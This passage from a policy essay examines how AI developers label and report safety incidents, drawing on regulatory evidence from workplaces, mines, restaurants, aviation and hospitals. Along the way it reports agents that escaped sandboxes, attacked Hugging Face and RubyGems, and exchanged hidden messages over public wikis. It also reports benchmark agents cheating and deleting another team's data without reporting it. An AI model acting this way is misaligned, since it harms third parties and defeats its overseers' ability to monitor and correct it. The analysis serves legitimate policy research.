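Mild language in public announcements proves little, since even the UK government's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, called its own mishap "unsanctioned agent behaviour". In the Irregular cases, "misconfiguration" was also largely accurate. Internal documents would be much better evidence, and investigators may obtain some. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena in the fall (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*) and has since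 sued the company.

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the related question of how freely employees can talk to an outside investigator. The company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

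OpenAI said that its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

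The three gave a different account. Korbak said the company told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni said they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking to a news outlet concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also feared that the company might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access.

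Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published its specific reasons. It may have had good grounds, and the accusation against Wang has no obvious connection with METR. But the remaining employees don't know the grounds either. If they believe Korbak's version, they have reason to choose their words to auditors carefully, and that could keep facts from investigators as effectively as a writing guide would.

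### Findings that developers chose to publish

The day before OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, it disclosed a separate incident. KQED reports that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that OpenAI had paused the model. No law required the company to tell the public.

OpenAI's disclosure counts against a simple forecast that developers will hide whatever embarrasses them. OpenAI made it before California opened its investigation, even though it raised doubts about the company's ability to contain its models. But the model had left a trace outside the company, and OpenAI may already have known it would have worse news to announce the next day.

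Anthropic's disclosure later that month is stronger evidence. Two of the three organizations that Claude had entered didn't know until Anthropic told them. Irregular knew about the problem, so it might have become public anyway, but the risk of that must have looked modest. Anthropic had also reported in an April system card that its Claude Mythos Preview model escaped a sandbox and posted details of the escape online, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). That admission was less damaging because the researchers had told the model to try to escape.

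OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face is weaker evidence of candor. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had announced the breach and reported it to law enforcement five days earlier. Someone might well have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway. Independent researchers also revealed other incidents. They reported in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software library, in May and had used public wikis to exchange thousands of messages. It isn't clear whether OpenAI knew about these episodes and kept quiet or had never noticed them.

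Together, the voluntary disclosures are strong evidence against a general forecast that developers will underreport incidents, but weaker evidence against a forecast that they will relabel them. OpenAI and Anthropic published facts in system cards and blog posts under headings they chose themselves, and they didn't have to say that a "critical safety incident" had occurred. Their willingness to describe what happened therefore doesn't show that they would accept the legal name for it.

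In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that dreaded the label would presumably not ask for more occasions to use it. But OpenAI had already faced the consequences of disclosing publicly, and a broader rule would make its competitors face them too.

### When a danger label sells the product

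Unlike a "death" label on a report about a heart valve, a "High" rating for hacking might help to sell a coding model, because the skills that let a model find flaws in other people's software also let it find flaws in the customer's. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, put the advance and the danger of GPT-5.3-Codex in the same headline. When OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, it described an incident "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", a phrase quoted by Common Dreams that could also appear in an advertisement. Willison linked to a commentary whose title asked whether the affair was "a very bad marketing stunt".

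A capability label therefore has a more complicated price than the word "release" does:

net cost of the label = stigma + cost of the extra duties − value as advertising

Suppose that a developer using the label loses 2 points from fear of a dangerous model and 4 from the required safeguards, but gains 3 from customers' admiration. It loses 3 points overall, so it would rather stay below the threshold. If it can use the label and argue that the safeguards don't apply, it gains 1 point instead, and it might even be tempted to claim the label for a model slightly below the threshold. Whatever its motive, OpenAI has used the label for GPT-5.3-Codex while arguing that the safeguards don't apply.

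Advertising can't explain every rating. In August, OpenAI said that Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). Pausing work on a flagship model is expensive, which makes the announcement more credible than a label that costs nothing.

The advertising value also varies between categories. Customers may pay for a model that hacks well, but few will pay for one that deceives its supervisors or escapes their control. If advertising drives disclosure, developers should publish high ratings for cyber ability sooner and more prominently than bad results on loss of control. OpenAI's record in September fits this prediction, since it rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks and published no tier for loss of control. Its July disclosure of the model that escaped to GitHub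 fits less well, because that was a failure of control. Two observations from one company can't establish whether advertising is the motive, but comparing categories tests this better than counting labels does.

The five predictions therefore apply more strongly to incident labels than to capability labels. Incident labels have little value as advertising, and the Hugging Face attack brought OpenAI a subpoena and a lawsuit, so the older evidence is a reasonable guide to how organizations will treat them. For capability labels, especially in cybersecurity, that evidence could even point in the wrong direction.

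### Why the older evidence may not carry over

Everhart and colleagues could study millions of reports from thousands of device makers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each may have a few reportable incidents a year or none. If incidents are independent, a developer that reports everything and averages four reports a year would still file one or none in about 9 percent of years by chance. A single year with few reports would be weak evidence of dishonesty. One company's reporting habits could also dominate the totals, as Tesla's do for driver assistance.

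Staying silent may also be harder in a small group. Receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment guessed too high when strangers withheld their numbers. Journalists covering AI had only a few developers to check, and Sabin pointed out that Google had been one of the few without a disclosed breach. Nobody would have noticed one silent firm in a market of thousands. This is a reason to expect more disclosure from AI developers than the laboratory evidence suggests, at least once one of them has disclosed.

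Outsiders also have less evidence to check a developer's reports against. Michigan could check employers' reports against hospital records, and Lambert could match Tesla's redacted reports with local news. An AI model that breaks into another company leaves traces there. Hugging Face, the independent researchers and later the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found OpenAI's agents through such traces. But when a model lies to its monitors inside a developer's own network, only the developer has the evidence. KQED concluded that nobody in government could tell how often models had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it.

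Sometimes the developer itself doesn't know that its system misbehaved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack when it asked for its stolen credentials to be revoked and heard that this had already happened. Küsters argues that a reviewer who could spot misbehavior in one agent's record may still miss it among millions. A device maker's silence about a death it knew of suggests a motive, but an AI developer's silence may more often mean that it hasn't looked for misbehavior or couldn't detect it.

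The biggest difference may be that an AI model's test results depend on the testers' effort. Whether a patient with a heart valve has died doesn't depend on how hard the manufacturer looks, but a model's measured ability can rise months after release because someone has found a better way to prompt it or given it better tools. A developer that honestly reported "below the threshold" in March may therefore be wrong by June, even though nobody has changed the model or relabeled anything. Comparisons between developers are unreliable for the same reason, since the one with the most "High" models may have the most dangerous models or just the most persistent testers.

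## Should reports be public or confidential?

Confidential reports would keep a developer from looking worse than its competitors just because it tests its models more thoroughly. They would also remove public pressure to make the models safer, and in some industries that pressure seems to have reduced harm.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

In 2009 OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a large enough penalty. The cutoff was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the effect of publicity. A workplace fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but the first is more likely to appear in the local newspaper.

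Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. OSHA didn't follow its cutoff strictly, so a penalty just above it raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Later inspections near those workplaces found an average of 0.40 fewer violations. The estimated effect of an actual press release is therefore

0.40 / 0.24 = about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

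With a press release, the average number of violations was 73 percent lower than the 2.3 without one. Johnson still found fewer violations two to three years after the penalty. He estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement. In a 2017 draft, he put the number at 40 or more, so the estimate depends heavily on how one makes the comparison.

Underreporting can't easily explain the result, because inspectors found the violations. Employers may still have become better at hiding hazards from them, and the publicity could have changed which workplaces OSHA inspected. To check the second possibility, Johnson looked separately at inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. Penalties fell by a similar amount in those inspections, though the estimate was less certain.

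The evidence on injuries is weaker. In a draft, Johnson counted inspections that followed a death or the hospitalization of at least three workers, and found 47 percent fewer near workplaces just above the cutoff. OSHA learns about many such accidents from employers, so underreporting could explain part of the decrease, though deaths are hard to hide.

Johnson also found that a press release reduced violations substantially where unions were strong, but he found no improvement where they were weak. He suggests that workers with bargaining power used the news to demand safer conditions. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the agency's press releases more than its fines.

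### Mine safety in financial reports

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required listed companies that own American mines to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. They also had to file a Form 8-K when they received an "imminent danger order", which signals a particularly serious safety breach. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) already published these records on its website, so the law made them more prominent without giving investors new information.

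In 2017, Christensen and colleagues published a study of the law's effects that compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners did not. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that safety citations fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while productivity fell by 0.9 percent. Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* reports that the study covered 151 listed owners and measured citations per hour of inspection.

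Investors seem to have noticed the filings. The median share price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a company disclosed a citation on Form 8-K than when the citation appeared only on MSHA's website. However, *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to coal companies' safety disclosures. The results may differ because the second study looked at periodic reports, in which the news is older and investors have many other figures to read.

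Mines can't reduce their citations by reporting less, because MSHA's inspectors issue them, but mine operators report their own injuries. According to a federal audit described by Claims Journal (2014), operators benefit from low reported rates, and MSHA had only a rough estimate of underreporting. In Illinois, 71 percent of mining-related compensation claims were missing from MSHA's injury data, according to the UIC MINER Center's *Evaluation of the Completeness of Injury and Illness Reporting*.

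If only 29 percent of injuries reach the federal data, a small change in reporting could produce the whole fall in injuries:

0.29 × (1 − 0.13) = 0.25

Listed companies could have produced the drop in recorded injuries just by reporting 25 percent of their injuries instead of 29 percent. But Illinois may be unusual, and some of the missing claims may not have met MSHA's criteria for reporting. The fall in productivity also suggests that safety really improved, because taking more care may slow a mine's work slightly, while hiding injuries gives it no reason to slow down.

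Even a real improvement at these mines might not make miners safer overall. Christensen warned in *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that listed companies may leave the most dangerous mines to private or foreign owners, who don't have to make these disclosures. He saw little evidence that such owners do better on social issues.

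### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began issuing a grade card after each hygiene inspection, and most of its cities soon required restaurants to display the cards. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B, although revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the cards were introduced.

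Higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Inspectors may relabel a B restaurant as an A because they are reluctant to drive away its customers. The Transparency Policy Project cites some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time, and research that found grade inflation in San Diego. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which neither restaurants nor inspectors control. They compared admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California and with admissions for other digestive illnesses, and estimated that the cards had reduced foodborne illness admissions by 20 percent.

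Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and officials often cited the hospital figure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, later extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since about 1994. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. After they corrected the method, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

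In a published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California, but acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only against the center and north of the state, not the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. That is possible, since restaurant chains operate across county lines, but it can't explain a decline that began years before the first card.

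The 20 percent figure is therefore unreliable, but grading may still have prevented some illness. A few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that better methods could miss even a substantial effect. They did not dispute that scores rose or that customers paid attention to the grades.

Publishing reports can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite a study which found that published report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients.

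### How pilots report their mistakes

OSHA, MSHA and Los Angeles County publicized their own inspectors' findings, so an organization could not avoid publicity by keeping quiet. Frontier AI incident reports, by contrast, depend mainly on what developers choose to admit. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because often only the crew knows that a pilot misheard an instruction or nearly landed on the wrong runway.

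The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licenses, started a reporting program in 1975. It soon concluded that people would trust the program more if someone else handled the reports. Since 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System with FAA funding.

Suppose a pilot climbs 600 feet above her assigned altitude and reports it to NASA, with her name and contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts read the report and may call her with questions. They remove her name and other identifying details and return the strip to her with a date stamp. NASA puts many of the anonymous reports in a public database and sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

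The FAA can't use her report to punish her, but may learn of the mistake from radar data. It can then still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her license if she meets these conditions:

- She filed the report within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she was unqualified to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

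The date-stamped strip is her proof that she reported in time.

The program doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports one, NASA passes the report to the authorities with the name attached. A pilot therefore can't use the system to hide a crash, which investigators examine separately and in public. But public reporting on accidents is incomplete worldwide. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57 percent of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report.

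NASA has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year arriving in recent years. Analysts can find plenty of examples in them of how things go wrong, but can't use them to calculate how often, because people choose whether to report, NASA does not verify most accounts, and several people may describe the same event.

News of accidents also affects how many reports people file. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* describes a study of American commercial aviation in which past accidents helped predict the number of voluntary reports. Reports may therefore rise after a crash because people are paying more attention, not because flying has become more dangerous.

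It is hard to say how much the system has improved safety because it covers the whole country, so there is no comparable group of American pilots without it. Not all pilots feel safe reporting, either. In interviews cited by the same paper, pilots operating in Greece said that fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers discouraged them from reporting.

The system also mainly protects individuals, such as a pilot who wants to keep her license. A company has to consider how customers, investors and competitors would react to its report, and immunity from a fine doesn't protect it from those reactions.

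### Smaller penalties for companies that confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic check of its operations can avoid the punitive part of the fine. It must generally disclose the violation within 21 days of discovery and correct it within 60 days. A company that finds the violation voluntarily in some other way can have that part of the fine reduced by 75 percent. EPA can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

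For the factory in the earlier example, such a policy removes much of the legal reason not to buy a vapor sensor.

The evidence on the policy is mixed. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies disclosed were typically less serious than those EPA detected itself, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. This is partly because the policy excludes the most harmful violations, but the pattern also suggests that companies used the discount mainly for violations they lost little by admitting.

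*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Immunity from prosecution also made disclosure more likely. Leniency therefore seems to work alongside enforcement and may do little without it.

A later study by the same researchers, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that regulators shifted their attention away from companies that had disclosed violations and promised to police themselves. The companies' compliance and environmental performance also improved, though better-run companies may be more likely to volunteer, so it is hard to know how much the program contributed. Still, these companies seem to have been treated better for disclosing than listed companies that admit to a "material weakness".

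### Confidential reports of cyberattacks

The 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure requires companies to report a substantial attack to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, but it protects them by limiting how the reports can be used. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request. Regulators can't base an enforcement action on information they got solely from a report, and people suing the company can't use the report as evidence.

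A company that doesn't report loses this protection. CISA can demand information from it, by subpoena if necessary, and can pass the subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators. This is close to Kaplow and Shavell's scheme.

The law left the details to CISA, and companies have no duty to report until the agency's final rule takes effect. CISA published a proposal in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. Because of the delay, there is little evidence yet on whether confidentiality makes companies more willing to report attacks.

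### Combining publicity and confidentiality

An agency can publicize what inspectors find but keep confessions confidential. Suppose a company pays 2 if it confesses and 10 if inspectors catch it, inspectors catch one in five companies that stay silent, and publicity costs a company another 5.

| What the agency publishes | Cost of confessing | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
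| Confessions and inspectors' findings | 7 | 3 |
| Inspectors' findings only | 2 | 3 |

Companies will keep quiet about problems if an agency publishes everything, including what they report themselves. Publishing only what inspectors find gives companies a reason to come forward, because they want to avoid the publicity. OSHA's press releases worked this way, since employers couldn't trigger one just by reporting an injury.

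This design depends on inspectors finding what companies don't report. If the chance of detection is 1 percent instead of 20, the average loss from staying silent is only 0.15, and the company won't accept a loss of 2 to confess. When an AI model deceives its developer inside the developer's own network, the chance of detection may be closer to 1 percent. Publicity is more useful where outsiders can discover the facts, as they can when a model breaks into someone else's computers.

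Another option is to keep the details confidential and publish only totals. The public learns something about the industry but can't tell which organizations are responsible. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models what happens to staff who report problems in Britain's National Health Service. In the model, publishing outcomes under each hospital organization's name helps because readers can tell whether it investigated a report or ignored it. Anonymous national statistics don't provide this benefit. The result is theoretical, but it fits Johnson's finding that publicity works when particular people can act on it.

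An agency can also publish names after a delay. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve has waited about two years after each discount window loan to name the bank that borrowed. The delay may have reduced the stigma of borrowing from the window, but it doesn't seem to have removed it. For AI, a short delay could give a developer time to fix a flaw before others exploit it, but a report published after two years might describe a model that nobody uses anymore.

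Finally, a rule can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. If a developer reported that one of its agents had turned off its own monitoring, prosecutors couldn't use the report as evidence, but they could still obtain the agent's logs and charge the company based on them. The company would have less to fear from reporting but would gain no immunity for carelessness. However, like the narrower protection in the federal law on chemical releases, such a rule would not reduce label stigma if the report became public.

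### Anonymity among a handful of companies

CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organizations. If CISA announced that one of them had suffered a certain kind of attack, readers would have little chance of guessing which. California's anonymized annual report will cover only a few developers, so readers may find it easier to guess which one an incident involved.

Suppose a report covers five companies and lists one critical safety incident without naming the company involved. If a journalist calls all five, and four deny that the incident was theirs while the fifth declines to comment, the journalist can infer that it was the fifth company's, just as customers can infer why a restaurant has no certificate on its door. The fifth company could lie, but SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A journalist couldn't identify the company this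 way if the report covered 316,000 organizations.

Competitors can learn even more, because each knows how many incidents it reported itself. If the total is two and a company filed one of them, it knows one of the other four filed the second.

The details can also identify a company. An anonymous summary of the Hugging Face attack might describe how agents in a hacking test escaped through a software download service and broke into a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who had followed the news would recognize OpenAI. The state could remove such details, but other developers would then learn little about how to prevent a similar escape. NASA can publish a useful account of a misheard instruction without identifying the pilot because thousands of pilots could have written it.

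Even if nobody guesses which organization filed an anonymous report, each one bears a larger share of the blame in a small industry. Suppose an anonymously reported incident lowers public trust in an industry by 10 points, split evenly among its members. Among 1,000 hospitals, each loses 0.01 points, so the one that reported the incident would have gained almost nothing by staying silent. Among five AI developers, each loses 2 points. The one that reported the incident could have avoided that loss by staying silent, and the other four lose 8 points between them for something they didn't do.

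Statistical agencies often protect people's privacy by withholding small counts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention hides death counts below ten in many of its public tables. If California applied the same rule to critical safety incidents, it might have nothing to publish for years. Combining several years would produce larger totals, but they would arrive too late to warn anyone. Combining California's reports with New York's would help less than it seems, because mostly the same companies will report to both states.

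Developers therefore can't rely on anonymous totals to protect them from stigma. Limits on how regulators and courts may use a report don't depend on keeping the company's name secret, so they should work about as well for five companies as for 316,000.

A system like NASA's might also work better for AI companies' employees than for the companies themselves. The companies employ thousands of people, so an independent body could hide which engineer reported that a model evaded its monitoring, even if readers guessed the company. The engineer would still need to trust that body, and would need protection if only three people knew about the incident.

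## Which definitions, deadlines and checks make relabeling harder?

Confidentiality and leniency make honest reporting less damaging to an organization, but the organization still chooses how to label an event. Rules can also limit that choice or make dishonest labeling riskier. Nine features of rules do this in different ways, and each can backfire.

| Feature of the rule | What it mainly counters | Possible side effect |
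|---|---|---|
| A trigger based on observable facts | Relabeling | Organizations change the fact that sets off the duty |
| A low threshold, with severity decided by the regulator | Relabeling | A flood of trivial reports |
| A neutral name | Any response to stigma | The name tells readers less, and the stigma may return |
| A short deadline from first awareness | Strategic timing | Thin or mistaken first reports |
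| A duty to test and monitor | Avoided discovery | Easy tests that satisfy the rule and find little |
| Comparison with outside data | Relabeling and underreporting | Neglect of events that leave no outside trace |
| Unannounced audits | Relabeling and underreporting | High costs for both sides |
| Protected channels for employees | Relabeling and underreporting | Managers tell fewer people about incidents |
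| A penalty for misclassifying that exceeds the cost of reporting | Relabeling | Defensive reports, or less testing |

### Facts that an outsider could check

Relabeling is easiest when the trigger for disclosure depends on an opinion. A factory manager can argue about whether a leak was "maintenance", but he can't dispute for long the readings from an air monitor outside the fence. If the trigger is a checkable fact, a company that avoids the label has to misstate the fact, which is easier to prove than poor judgment.

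A clear trigger doesn't guarantee reports, though, as the unreported hospitalizations in Michigan show. Organizations may also change the fact that triggers a report. Stitches are easy to verify, so some supervisors ask clinics to use adhesive strips instead. A trigger is therefore harder to evade if it depends on the harm, or on what the machine did, than if it depends on how the organization responded.

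California's SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". According to the text in AGORA, the department must consider whether people outside the company could verify who is covered. The required review does not include the definition of "critical safety incident", which depends far more on the developer's opinion.

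### A low threshold, with severity decided later

If the factory had to report every escape of vapor, however small, and the agency decided which were serious, the manager would have no milder heading to choose. He could still play down the leak in his description, but the agency could ask questions and change the rating.

The obvious drawback of a very wide trigger is the volume of reports. The project Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving AI agents. Its site, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, rates 40.7 percent of the incidents as negligible, 38.1 percent as minor and 3.4 percent, or 121, as severe. The complaints are unverified and an AI classifier sorted them, but they give a rough idea of what such a trigger would bring in. If an official spent half an hour on each one, finding the 121 severe cases would take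 about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

California would soon have this problem, because its Office of Emergency Services must review every developer's report, and the FDA's experience with device reports shows how easily staff can fall behind.

The same flood of reports may weaken the stigma. If a negligible incident scores 0, a minor one 1, a significant one 10 and a severe one 100, the average harm under a label covering only the significant and severe incidents in the collection would be about 25. Under a label covering every rated incident, it would be about 5.5. In the worked model, the broader label would cost a company about a fifth as much as the narrower one, if readers noticed how mild most of the reports were.

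Readers also lose information, which is why the regulator's rating matters. That rating may acquire a stigma of its own, but the company doesn't assign it. Rating incidents on more than one scale can help. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalog of 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, scores each case separately for how far the agent overstepped and how much it concealed. Twenty-five cases involved both overstepping and concealment. Two scores can show that an agent did something small and hid it carefully, which a single label such as "critical" would obscure.

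### Renaming incidents in English hospitals

Hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) used to separate "Serious Incidents" from other events that harmed or could have harmed patients. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* (2022) abolished that alarming category, so all these events are now called "patient safety incidents".

The duties changed along with the name. The old framework required hospital organizations to investigate every serious incident. According to Patient Safety Learning, the health service now wants them to investigate where they can achieve the most, including events that would not have met the old definition. The drawback is that a hospital can now choose not to investigate an event that it once would have had to investigate. Because the duties changed too, nobody can attribute any change in reporting after 2022 to the new name alone.

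The reform kept a more alarming label, the "never event". The health service introduced it in 2009 for incidents it considered wholly preventable because strong national safeguards existed, such as a connector that physically prevents staff from giving a drug by the wrong route. NHS England's *Never Events framework* notes that people often mistake never events for the worst kind of incident, though many cause no serious long-term harm.

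In 2024 the health service asked whether to keep the framework. NHS England's *Detailed findings from the 2024 consultation on the Never Events framework* gives the preferences of 864 respondents:

| Option | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Keep the framework as it is | 8% |
| Abolish it | 18% |
| Limit the list to events with strong safeguards | 26% |
| Design a new system that doesn't require every event to be wholly preventable | 48% |

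Many respondents associated the term with blame, and only three said people understood it well and it should stay for consistency. The Care Quality Commission, which regulates hospitals, supported a new system provided it removed the term's negative connotations for staff.

Testimony this direct about a name is rare, but people chose whether to respond, and the consultation document had already presented harm to staff as a reason for change. Staff may also dislike the compulsory investigation that comes with the label as much as the word itself.

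The responses also don't show that hospitals avoid using the label. According to Higgs LLP's *What do NHS Never Events mean for patients?*, hospitals initially reported 416 never events between April 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 403 met the definition, so hospitals applied the label too readily in 13 cases. Neither figure would include events they wrongly left out.

The "never event" label doesn't seem to have done much to prevent the events either. NHS England found that the never events that had become rarer were those with stronger safeguards, such as engineering controls. Those with weaker safeguards stayed about as common.

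If the health service moved the same events under a new heading such as "priority learning event", the old stigma could follow, because journalists would probably work out what the name meant within a year or two. The Federal Reserve relaunched its discount window in 2003 and few banks came back, although a higher interest rate may explain that. A new name is more likely to escape the stigma if the mix of events changes too. Abolishing the serious class may work for longer than renaming it, because no separate heading would remain, but hospitals could come to dread the decision to investigate instead.

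NHS England published the outcome of its *Never Events framework consultation 2024* in September 2025 and began exploring alternatives to the Never Events category, but it has not yet chosen one. Hospitals must keep using the category in the meantime.

### Early reports that the company must correct

If a deadline starts when an organization reaches its own conclusion, the organization can delay reporting by not reaching one, as General Motors did for about 20 months. The deadline can instead start when any employee or contractor first learns the basic facts. The organization may not yet know the cause or the right category, so it needs to be able to file a provisional report and correct it later.

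Reporting of never events works somewhat like this. Hospitals report apparent cases as soon as possible, and the health service publishes the figures as provisional. Only about 3 percent of the 416 reports failed to meet the definition, so quick reports can be mostly accurate. But hospitals have a fixed list to consult, so an AI developer interpreting an agent's logs would probably make more mistakes.

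Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend a report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. That is too weak for a company that, like Cruise, leaves its first version uncorrected. If the law required developers to correct a report within, say, five days of learning that it was wrong or incomplete, failing to do so would be a separate violation with its own date.

Short deadlines have drawbacks. Engineers have to write reports while they are still trying to contain the incident, and a false alarm can hurt a company if the public sees it. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also rewards companies that never find out.

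### A duty to look

A law can close that gap by requiring the vapor sensor. For AI models, a bare instruction to "test" would achieve little, because a developer can test weakly in so many ways. A rule could specify how rare a behavior the tests must be able to catch. If a model misbehaves in a fraction f of independent runs, the number of runs needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once is

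n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

For a behavior that occurs in 1 percent of runs, n is 299. For one that occurs in 0.1 percent, n is 2,995. Anthropic searched its own records and found a rate of about one run in 23,500, for which n would be roughly 70,000.

The case for requiring a minimum number of tests rests mostly on theory like Arlen's. A common minimum would reduce the disadvantage of testing carefully, because every developer would have to do at least that much. But a developer could meet the minimum with easy tasks, or with an agent that lacks the tools it has in real use. The regulator would therefore need some control over how the tests are designed, as well as how many are run.

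### Comparing reports with outside records

AI regulators have no equivalent of Michigan's hospital records, but victims such as Hugging Face can supply some of the missing evidence. California could compare incident reports from the public with those filed by developers, and ask for an explanation when a victim reports an incident that the developer didn't. It could also check developers' filings against METR's catalog. Most of the catalog's 44 cases probably fall below the state's reporting threshold, but developers would have to explain why they didn't report them, and inconsistent explanations would be informative.

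Outsiders can also measure the models themselves. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one test, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

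Gray Swan has run 20 models through 25 scenarios. The results vary enormously:

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tests every model in the same way, so a developer can't improve its score by testing less. The test items are also private, which keeps them out of training data. A regulator could use the scores to decide which developers to check first. Suppose two developers with equally popular agents both report no incidents in a year, but one's agents cheat in half of the test runs and the other's in fewer than 1 in 100. The first developer's report is harder to believe.

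The scores can't show that anyone relabeled anything, because they measure what a model does, not what its developer knew or filed. Few of the cheats would count as critical safety incidents under any definition. The tracker also covers released models, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that developers were still testing internally.

A test of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss behavior as rare as the incidents Anthropic found. Small differences between models also mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The UK government's AI Security Institute measures cheating with an automated monitor and warns that the monitor may miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds.

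Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A regulator that relied on the scores would still want a second source.

### What universities report while auditors are watching

The best evidence on audits comes from American universities. The federal Clery Act requires them to report crimes on campus, and a high number of sexual assaults can put off students and their parents. Some universities have been accused of relabeling. ThinkProgress reported allegations that the University of Southern California recorded sexual assaults as "personal injuries".

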